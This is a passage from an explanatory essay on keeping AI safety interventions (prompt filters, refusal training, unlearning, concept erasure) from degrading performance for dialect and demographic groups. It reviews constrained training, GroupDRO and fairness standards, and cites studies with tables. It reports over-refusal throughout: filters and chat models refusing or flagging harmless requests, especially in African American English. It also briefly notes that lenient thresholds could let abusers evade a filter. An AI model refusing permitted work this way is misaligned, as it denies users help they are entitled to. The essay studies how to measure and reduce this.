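
L = H(new model) + Σ λ_g × [R_g(new model) − R_g(old model) − ε]

The sum runs over all groups. Each multiplier λ_g is the price of going over budget for that group, and it can't be negative. Training alternates between changing the weights to lower L and updating every multiplier:

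λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + η × [R_g(new model) − R_g(old model) − ε])

The step size η sets how fast the multipliers change. A group's multiplier rises when the group is over budget and falls when the group is under budget, but never below zero. The next table continues the example with η = 1, using invented rises in loss and multipliers calculated from the formula.

| Update | Rise in loss, A | Rise in loss, B | Multiplier, A | Multiplier, B |
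|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.60 |

Group A never goes over budget, so it adds nothing to the objective and does not interfere with removing harm. A penalty on the average loss could not give weight to group B without also giving weight to group A. Group B makes up only 5% of the average, so giving it a weight of 0.62 would take an overall penalty of 12.4, which would give group A an unnecessary weight of 11.8.

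The multipliers adjust late, which can make training swing between protecting a group and neglecting it. This matters because the developer normally releases the last version of the model, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out. *AL-CoLe* (2025) reports smoother training of a fairness-constrained classifier with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds an extra penalty for breaking the limits. The last version of the classifier was also slightly more accurate and stayed closer to its limits.

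Entesari and Fazlyab don't use a multiplier that builds up over time. Before each training step, their method checks whether the planned change to the weights would push the model towards breaking the limit, and if so makes the smallest correction that prevents it. They used the method to keep three chat models safe during further training on data that was half harmful, and it did better than the seven earlier defences they tested. They had only one limit, but with many groups the correction would have to satisfy all the limits at once.

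### The closest test so far

The closest thing to a test of the group retention constraint comes from pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting most of its weights. Pruning can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while severely reducing accuracy for small groups. *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) limited how much each group's accuracy drop could exceed the overall drop, and enforced these limits with one multiplier per group.

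The table shows the largest excess fall for any group, in percentage points. The first two rows are for a face classifier, where each combination of race and gender is a group. The last row is for a classifier of everyday images, where each of the 100 categories is a group.

| Test | Training images, no limits | Training images, limits | New images, no limits | New images, limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
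| Faces, 90% of weights deleted | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Faces, 92.5% deleted | 30.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Everyday images, 92.5% deleted | 3.0 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

The limits worked on the training images, even with 100 groups, and added almost no computation. They made little difference on new images, where the small improvements were within the variation between training runs. Hashemizadeh and colleagues found the same weakness in every method they compared. A limit that holds in training therefore does not prove that each group's capability is protected.

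Their limit on each group's loss of accuracy is relative to the overall loss. Pruning removes capacity, so some loss may be unavoidable, and they wanted to spread it evenly across groups. In harm removal, a relative limit would allow a model to become 20 points less accurate for everyone, which the group retention constraint would rule out.

One of their techniques would carry over well to refusal rates. Accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. They instead used the loss to update the weights and the measured accuracy to update the multipliers. A refusal rate also changes in jumps, so a developer could use the probability of a refusal to update the weights and the measured refusal rate to update the multipliers.

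### Helping the group that does worst

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) is a better-known way to protect groups. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, whatever that group's loss was before. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave each group a weight q_g and updated it during training:

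q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss of group g), then rescale so that the weights add up to 1

If η is 0.01 and two groups' losses stay at 1.0 and 0.1, the first group's weight is about 2.5 times the second's after 100 updates, so the first group's examples change the model more.

GroupDRO and the group retention constraint can choose different models. Suppose that two interventions remove the same amount of harm and leave these losses:

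| | SAE | AAE | Highest loss | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | |
| Intervention 1 | 2.60 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Intervention 2 | 2.03 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 0.04 |

GroupDRO selects the first intervention because its highest group loss is lower. A retention budget of 0.05 rules out the first and allows the second. This constraint limits the damage an intervention can do to any group, but it leaves the baseline gap in place. GroupDRO may narrow that gap, but it doesn't protect a well-served group until that group becomes the worst served. It could therefore have left uncorrected much of the damage that filtering did to performance on text about Hispanic Americans in the study by Welbl and colleagues.

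A developer could combine the two by minimising the largest rise in loss instead of the highest loss. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026) gives an example of another limit, which keeps every group's loss from exceeding the overall average by more than a set amount. This limit covers gaps that existed before the removal as well as those it adds, but a developer could partly meet it by making the model worse for the groups it serves best.

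### Balanced sampling and reweighting

Two simpler remedies change how much each group counts in training. One is reweighting, which OpenAI used on the filtered images for DALL·E 2. The other, balanced sampling, draws examples from every group equally often. If two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, balanced sampling has on average the same effect as weighting their examples by 0.53 and 10. The developer sets these weights in advance, so they stay the same even if the small group turns out to be easier to learn than a larger one.

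Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training, balanced sampling and GroupDRO on three tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the worst-performing group on new examples.

| Task | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird (Waterbirds) | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

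Both remedies lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On the two image tasks, balanced sampling achieved most of the gain. On the language task, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group.

GroupDRO helped much less when the researchers let the models fit their training data perfectly. On CelebA, the lowest group accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. Every group's training loss was close to zero, so GroupDRO had no group to prioritise, yet the models still did poorly on new pictures of the rare group. With GroupDRO, the lowest group accuracy rose to 86.7% once the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the model from memorising its training examples.

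### Retraining a prompt filter

Kim and colleagues tested these remedies by retraining the small language model behind NSFW-T, the prompt filter that had wrongly flagged many harmless prompts in AAE and Chicano English. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share written in SAE, with the rest in the five dialects. For GroupDRO, they made 12 groups by combining the six varieties of English with the two labels, harmful and harmless. Each figure is an average of ten training runs, shown with its standard deviation.

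| Share of SAE in training | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary training | 95.04% | 68.17% ± 17.30 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary training | 97.72% | 84.58% ± 19.71 |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 98.70% | 90.79% ± 16.61 |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 98.73% | 91.50% ± 17.23 |
| 99.0% | Ordinary training | 99.95% | 99.54% ± 0.99 |
| 99.0% | Balanced sampling | 99.92% | 99.65% ± 0.37 |
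| 99.0% | GroupDRO | 99.99% | 99.92% ± 0.17 |

Almost all the unevenness came from harmless dialect prompts that the filter flagged as harmful. Training only on SAE was therefore enough to give this filter a dialect gap, although the experiment can't show that the original NSFW-T developed its gap the same way.

Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced sampling accounts for most of the improvement and that GroupDRO's focus on the worst group adds little, but the data are too noisy to support even the first claim. With ten runs and standard deviations of 17 to 20 points, each average has a standard error of 5 to 6 points. The gain from balanced sampling was 6 points, less than the standard error of the difference, which is about 8.

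The clearest result is that the filter needed few dialect prompts. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so a 0.5% share of dialect prompts was about 21, or roughly two for each combination of dialect and label, and a 1% share was about four for each. Adding some 20 dialect prompts helped the worst group more than either change of method did. Kim and colleagues say that collecting fully balanced safety data for marginalised dialects is "practically infeasible", but their results suggest that a developer may not need it.

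But the task may have been unusually easy. The harmful prompts came from a collection of risky prompts for image generators, while the harmless ones were captions of everyday photographs that GPT-5.4 had expanded into dense lists of keywords about lenses and lighting. A filter could score well by recognising which source a prompt came from. The casual wording of the translations may have hidden the keyword style of the harmless prompts, which would explain why nearly all the filter's errors were false alarms. Kim and colleagues checked that no prompt appeared in both the training and test sets, but the two sources could still differ in style. In real use, where harmful and harmless prompts can look alike, a filter would probably need many more than four examples of each kind.

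### Separate thresholds and matched pairs

A developer who cannot retrain a filter could give each dialect its own threshold. This suits a filter that separates harmful from harmless text equally well in two dialects but scores one of them higher overall, as NSFW-T did with AAE. Raising the threshold for AAE could bring both error rates close to those for SAE. This would work less well for Chicano English, where the filter was worse at separating harmful from harmless text, so reducing false alarms would make it miss more harmful prompts.

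Separate thresholds also require the filter to identify the dialect of every prompt, whereas balanced sampling and GroupDRO need group labels only during training. And if one dialect has a more lenient threshold, people can write abusive prompts in that dialect to get past the filter.

Counterfactual training uses matched pairs, such as one message in two dialects, and teaches the model to treat both versions alike. Garg and colleagues did this for toxicity classifiers by swapping identity terms such as "gay" and "straight". Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to dialect in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They had Llama-3.1-8B rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, with the same meaning in AAE and SAE, from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They then trained it to give both versions the score it had given the SAE version.

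When the model rated tweets one at a time, training reduced the average difference between dialects for about half of the traits and increased it for others. When it rated two versions of a tweet side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that the differences for both grew.

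This experiment concerned prejudice, not capability, but it shows that a model trained to treat pairs alike in one setting may not do so in another. Equal treatment also isn't enough to protect capability, because a model that refuses a harmless request in both dialects treats the pair equally but helps neither user. A developer who trains on matched pairs would still need to limit how much capability the model may lose on either version.

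### Where the limits would enter

Developers already use parts of this approach in several interventions. The table separates what researchers have tested from what remains a proposal.

| Intervention | Tested | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Balanced sampling and GroupDRO | A limit on wrongly flagged prompts for each group |
| Refusal and preference training | A limit on average harm | A limit on lost helpfulness for each group |
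| Unlearning | A limit on the average loss on the retain set | A separate limit for each group in the retain set |
| Concept erasure | A penalty for changing related concepts | A limit on lost picture quality for each group |

In refusal training, the natural starting point is Safe RLHF, a method that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarises. One model scores how helpful an answer is and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold, with one multiplier for the harm limit. A developer could add one more limit per group:

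refusal rate on harmless requests from group g ≤ ε

This limit is a simpler form of the group retention constraint, because a model refuses almost nothing before safety training, so R_g(old model) is close to zero. The limit would need to count evasions as refusals. Otherwise, the model could meet it by asking some users for more details instead of helping them. A limit based on the helpfulness score would also catch vague answers, but reward models were less accurate in AAE in Mire and colleagues' tests, so the score could miss some of the damage.

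The additional limits would need test prompts for each group but no additional models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF already has to train three models, which takes a lot of memory. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies GroupDRO's idea to preference training. Its groups can be people with different preferences or different kinds of task, such as helpful and harmful requests. It protects the group whose preferences the model fits worst, which may not be the group that loses the most capability from safety training.

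Unlearning needs the smallest change to protect every group. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) minimise the loss that measures forgetting while keeping the average loss on the retain set within a fixed percentage of its original value. A multiplier controls how much weight training gives to this limit. When the retain loss is within the limit, the multiplier can fall to zero and training can concentrate on forgetting. To protect groups, a developer would split the retain set by group and give each part its own limit and multiplier.

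The budget should then be a fixed amount rather than a percentage. If a 10% rise is acceptable, a dialect with a loss of 2.0 may rise by 0.20 and one with a loss of 3.0 by 0.30, which lets the gap between them grow. *SAUL* (2026) also treats unlearning as a constrained problem, and its tests include dangerous knowledge. Its aim of "forgetting enough" and no more would suit group limits, since forgetting more than safety requires uses up the groups' budgets for no benefit.

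For concept erasure, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, showed how to choose what to protect. They asked a language model for two lists: other names for the concept to erase, and similar concepts to keep. For "dog", the first list included "puppy" and the second included "cat". Their objective adds a penalty for changing the kept concepts:

average over kept concepts of certainty × ‖new output − old output‖²

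The certainty, from 0.2 to 1, reflects the language model's confidence that the concept belonged on the list. Xue and colleagues chose this approach because distances in CLIP can be misleading. CLIP places "dog" closer to "cat" than to "guide dog", so a developer who relied on distance might protect the wrong concepts.

The edited generators drew erased objects in about 1% of pictures, down from 83%. They drew similar objects not used in training almost as accurately as before (80.6% before editing, 79.6% after). For celebrities, accuracy on similar people fell from 93.2% to 87.0%; it was 68.4% with the erasure method that CRCE builds on. Comparisons with other methods need more caution, because generators edited with UCE drew only 15% of the similar objects correctly in this study, even though UCE did the least damage in the two studies described earlier.

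A developer erasing nudity could apply this by putting swimmers, breastfeeding mothers and patients with surgical scars on the list of concepts to keep. Xue and colleagues did not test demographic groups. Their penalty is an average, so good results for common kinds of people could hide damage to rarer ones, and a language model might leave some groups off the list. The group retention constraint would sort the kept concepts by sex, skin tone, body type and disability, and set a limit for each group.

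### When a limit for each group fails

The constraint needs group labels, and for dialect these are often wrong. In the C4 study by Deas and colleagues, only 23% of the documents that a dialect model was most confident about contained features of AAE. Suppose a developer used such labels, and the mislabelled text lost 0.02. The group would meet a budget of 0.05 even if real AAE had lost 0.15, because

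0.23 × 0.15 + 0.77 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05

Additional experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that GroupDRO still helps when the groups are imperfectly defined. Entesari and Fazlyab's method avoids labels by limiting the share of examples that get worse by more than a threshold. Their main experiments set that limit at 5%. If a group supplies 5% of the examples, all of them could get much worse without breaking the limit. The smoothed formula they train with is stricter because it gives more weight to examples that get much worse. With their settings, an example that gets worse by 0.40 counts as four violations instead of one. They used the method to preserve safety, so it is unknown how well it would protect small groups.

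Small groups are hard to protect even with perfect labels. Models train on small batches, and a batch of 16 examples has a 44% chance of containing no examples from a group that makes up 5% of the data. The multiplier would then change mostly by chance. Hashemizadeh and colleagues therefore estimated each group's accuracy from its most recent examples across many batches, which is steadier but partly out of date. The finished model is also hard to check, because measuring a small rise in refusals can take thousands of prompts per group.

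Small groups are also the easiest to memorise. In the filter experiment with 99.5% SAE, balanced sampling would have shown the model each dialect prompt roughly 500 times over the three passes of training. A model can learn to handle those few prompts without learning the dialect. Sagawa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.04 for a group of 2,500, so training gives the small group more weight. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 84.6% to 90.5%.

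Entesari and colleagues warn that unlearning can also overfit the retain set if it pushes the loss on that set below its original level. A limit on the loss helps because training stops rewarding further reductions once the loss is within the limit. A developer could also update the multipliers using prompts that the model never trains on, then test the result on a third set.

The limits may also be impossible to meet. If a group stays over its limit however the model is trained, its multiplier keeps rising until protecting the group outweighs removing harm. The rising multiplier is a useful warning, because training with an average penalty would reach a compromise without showing which groups lost capability.

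Some harm cannot be separated from capability using the text alone. With reclaimed slurs, for example, the same post can be harmless or abusive depending on who wrote it. A model given only the text must refuse both kinds equally often. If the developer lets it refuse at most 5% of the harmless posts, it will also refuse at most 5% of the identical abusive ones, whatever the multipliers. The developer has to accept more abuse, accept more wrongful refusals, or give the model information about the speaker and the context.

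## Which groups should be protected, and what should be equalised?

Before setting a limit for each group, a developer has to decide which groups to list and what each of them is owed. At least four standards of fairness could apply:

- Equal false positive rates: the intervention blocks the same share of harmless requests in every group.
- Equal final performance: the finished model works equally well for every group.
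- Equal loss: the intervention costs every group the same amount of capability.
- No group worse off: the finished model works at least as well for every group as it did before. The group retention constraint relaxes this standard by allowing a small loss.

These standards can conflict. Suppose a chat model initially refuses nothing and gives useful answers to 90% of group A's harmless requests and 60% of group B's. A developer can choose among four interventions that stop the same amount of abuse. Intervention 4 costs more because it includes extra training, which raises the share of useful answers to group B from 60% to 70%.

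| Intervention | Harmless requests refused, A | Harmless requests refused, B | Useful answers, A | Useful answers, B | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 90% | 60% | |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 81% | 54% | Equal false positive rates |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 81% | 51% | Equal loss |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 54% | 54% | Equal final performance |
| 4 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 63% | No group worse off |

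Each intervention meets only one standard. Intervention 4 is best for both groups but fails all three tests of equality. Intervention 3 achieves equal performance only by refusing more of group A's requests than intervention 1 does, which doesn't help group B. Likewise, intervention 2 achieves equal loss only by refusing more of group B's requests.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary cancer screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developer first reclassifies some Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to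 low risk, but the system then misses more cancers in white patients without helping any Black patients.

This happens because developers usually look for the most accurate system that meets a target for equality. Changing a system's least certain predictions lowers accuracy only slightly, and both groups have such predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. A report that gives only the gap between groups would not show this pattern.

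They propose setting a minimum for each group instead, such as the lowest acceptable share of cancers caught. For a chat model, this could be a minimum share of harmless requests answered usefully. A minimum of 54% would rule out intervention 2 in the example. It would allow intervention 3, but the developer would have no reason to choose it over intervention 1.

Levelling down is sometimes defensible as a temporary protest. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Levelling down can also make sense when groups compete for something scarce, but giving one user a useful answer rarely prevents another from getting one.

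Equal loss needs a similar safeguard. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how much pruning raised each group's loss, and defined perfect fairness as no difference between any two groups. This measures an added gap well, but as a target it has the same weakness as the relative limit described earlier, because a model could meet it even if every group lost a lot.

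*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) shows that tightening a fairness constraint doesn't always improve outcomes for the disadvantaged group it is meant to help. Tightening it can also violate the Pareto principle that a planner should favour an outcome everyone finds at least as good as the alternative.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, compare several standards using income predictions for workers in North Dakota. Age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for white workers. One common method minimises the largest regret, which is how far a group's error exceeds the lowest error possible for that group. It left white workers worse off than a simple prediction that ignored age, raising their error by 74% of the amount that using age could have reduced it. The researchers' own method gave each group 57% of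 its possible improvement.

Their method guarantees that no group ends up worse off than under the starting model, as long as the developer is free to keep that model. A developer removing harmful content may not have that option, because the starting model produces too much abuse, and so may be unable to avoid making some group worse off. Han and colleagues also conclude that no standard is best in every setting.

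### The trouble with equal false positive rates

Equal false positive rates are a questionable target because some groups attract more abuse than others. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the abuse aimed at each of two groups, and 80% of the texts it flags about each group are abusive.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts about the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Abusive texts | 100 | 400 |
| Abusive texts flagged | 80 | 320 |
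| Harmless texts flagged | 20 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 900 = 2.2% | 80 ÷ 600 = 13.3% |

A flag means the same thing for both groups, but the false positive rate is six times as high for group B.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that such a difference is not unfair in itself. Long discusses COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be rearrested. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. But its scores were calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. To equalise the false positive rates, a court would have to use different thresholds for the two groups, and so treat people with the same estimated risk differently. In the filter example, the developer would have to let through more of the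 abuse aimed at group B, which already receives the most.

Long's argument does not justify using a filter whose scores are not calibrated, such as one that scores harmless African American English (AAE) as abusive. Biased labels can make such scores look calibrated. Even if the filter in the example is fair in Long's sense, it blocks 13% of the harmless texts about group B, which is a good reason to improve it.

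### When uneven loss may be worth accepting

All four standards measure the capability a group loses but not the protection it gains. The groups that lose the most capability are often the ones targeted by the removed abuse. A Muslim user might accept a few more refusals of harmless questions about Islam if the alternative is a model that writes anti-Muslim abuse for anyone who asks. Requiring equal losses could therefore leave the most targeted group with less protection than it wants.

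This argument depends on the group getting the protection, which doesn't always happen. Yoon and colleagues showed this when they found a double penalty in languages other than English.

Filtering can also help some members of a group while harming others. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance and colleagues interviewed seven people who had labelled posts containing reclaimed slurs. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, which they saw as reclaimed mainly by cisgender gay men. A filter that blocks the word might spare this person some distress while silencing gay men who use it among themselves. The interviewee doubted whether reducing the harm to one person would justify harming others who use the word. Measuring only the overall effect on LGBT people would hide this conflict.

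A more precise filter can sometimes avoid the choice, as when Kim and colleagues added a few dialect prompts to a filter's training data. The case for accepting uneven loss is therefore strongest for loss that remains after the developer has tried such remedies. Some of that remaining loss will probably involve reclaimed slurs.

### Disagreement within communities

If a developer leaves these decisions to the affected community, its members may not agree. Chance and colleagues asked Black people, LGBT people and women to label 100 posts for each of three slurs, with six to nine people per slur. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across all the questions, alpha averaged 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. For the question of whether a moderation system should report a post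 as hate speech, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.25.

The lowest of these figures, for posts containing the n-word by authors assumed not to be Black, may exaggerate the disagreement, because alpha can be close to zero even when nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every question. Missing context caused some of the disagreement. For example, two people interpreted a post about "a lemonade moment" differently because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

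Chance and colleagues recruited a small number of annotators through organisations for Black, queer and women researchers in AI, so the study can't show how common each view is among Black people, LGBT people or women in general. It is still good evidence that belonging to the same group doesn't produce a single correct label, because even these fairly similar people disagreed.

People also disagree about whether a chatbot should use their dialect. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), three language models rewrote a chatbot's replies in light, medium or strong AAE, and twelve students who regularly used AAE rated the conversations. They rated the Standard American English (SAE) version highest on every measure, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role.

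The results for speech were different. Eight students rated spoken versions of the chatbot, and they preferred to hear the same SAE replies in an African American voice rather than a standard American one. They seem to have welcomed some signs of a shared identity, but not AAE as the models wrote it.

The students may have disliked the quality of the AAE rather than the idea of a chatbot using it. The models were supposed to write like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters said most sounded like a young man. The versions with the strongest AAE relied heavily on respelling words to imitate pronunciation, and the students found them the most offensive. All the students came from one university, and they judged finished conversations instead of talking to the chatbot themselves.

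A larger experiment found a less uniform preference for SAE. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, recruited 498 speakers of AAE and 487 users of queer slang. Participants answered hard questions about short videos, with suggestions from one agent that used SAE and another that used their own dialect or slang. The AAE speakers trusted the SAE agent slightly more and preferred it overall. The users of queer slang had no significant preference, though they found the SAE agent less frustrating and felt more connected to the one that used slang.

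Comments from the AAE speakers ranged from "Her answers felt more like me talking" to complaints that the agent's AAE sounded like a joke. GPT-4 had written the dialect phrases, so this study too tested machine-written AAE rather than speakers' own writing.

### Understanding a dialect and writing it

These preferences concern what a model writes, and they do not justify a model that misunderstands AAE or blocks harmless requests written in it. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* cites earlier findings that models do worse on language understanding tasks when the prompts are in AAE.

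Speakers of other dialects make a similar distinction. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six dialects compared two versions of a chatbot's replies, one with dialect features suited to a user's message and one in a style meant for an assistant. They preferred the assistant style in 53 to 99% of comparisons, depending on the dialect. Some commented that features which sounded natural from a user were too informal for a chatbot.

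A model may still need to write in a dialect, particularly when it edits or continues a user's text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found it hurtful when models changed their AAE to Standard American English, and wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. A sensible target would therefore be for a model to understand everyone equally well and be able to write in a dialect when a user wants it. A developer who measured only how often a model replies in AAE could confuse a user's preference with a lost capability.

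### Who chooses the groups?

Developers and researchers choose the groups, often according to what they can label, and their choice affects who is protected. Finch and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of African Americans speak African American English (AAE), and some people who are not African American speak it too. A limit for Black users and a limit for AAE would therefore protect overlapping but different sets of people.

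A single label can also hide differences within a group. Some features of AAE are more common among Southern or working-class speakers. Deas and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist changed which features were most common in the data, and they suggest that filtering may therefore affect AAE speakers differently depending on region and class. A limit on the average loss for AAE would not reveal these differences.

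Intersectional groups can also lose a lot without any limit being broken. A model could meet a limit for women as a whole while becoming much worse for disabled women. People who belong to no listed group have even less protection. Training that limits the loss for listed groups may shift some of it onto people outside them, because the training objective does not penalise that.

Longer lists of protected groups help, but they require more data and leave a smaller sample for each group. Developers could let communities propose groups and check the results, although the disagreement over reclaimed slurs shows that a few representatives cannot speak for everyone. Developers could also let users set their own filters. Chance and colleagues warn that this shifts the work of moderation onto users, and that a simple switch for the n-word would not suit African Americans who use it in a reclaimed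 sense but don't want to see it used as abuse.

### The privacy cost of group labels

Protecting groups usually requires knowing which texts or people belong to them. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a system without this information may be unable to treat groups differently, and may then make them equal by making them all worse off. But labels for race, religion, sexuality or disability can expose people to discrimination if the labels leak or someone uses them for another purpose.

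For most of the standards, a developer can label prompts instead of users. Paid volunteers could write harmless requests in their own dialect or about their own group, and the developer could use these to train and test the model. The finished model would not need information about who was using it. Volunteers from small groups would still need protection, since their writing may be easy to trace to them.

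Identifying live users is harder to justify, although it could help a filter handle reclaimed slurs. Chance and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word differed from their annotators' judgments by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the annotators assumed that the author was not Black, and by 0.42 when they assumed that the author was Black. The researchers still oppose predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because it would support surveillance. A hostile government could use a classifier built to protect gay users' speech to identify those users.

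Collecting more text from a community has its own drawbacks. People may have written the text for friends, without expecting a company to train a model on it. One AAE speaker in the study by Basoah and colleagues disliked the idea of AI using the dialect, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Asking for consent would respect such objections but leave the developer with less text. If contributors later withdraw their text, the model may get worse for the rest of their group, as it did in the unlearning experiments by De Min and colleagues.
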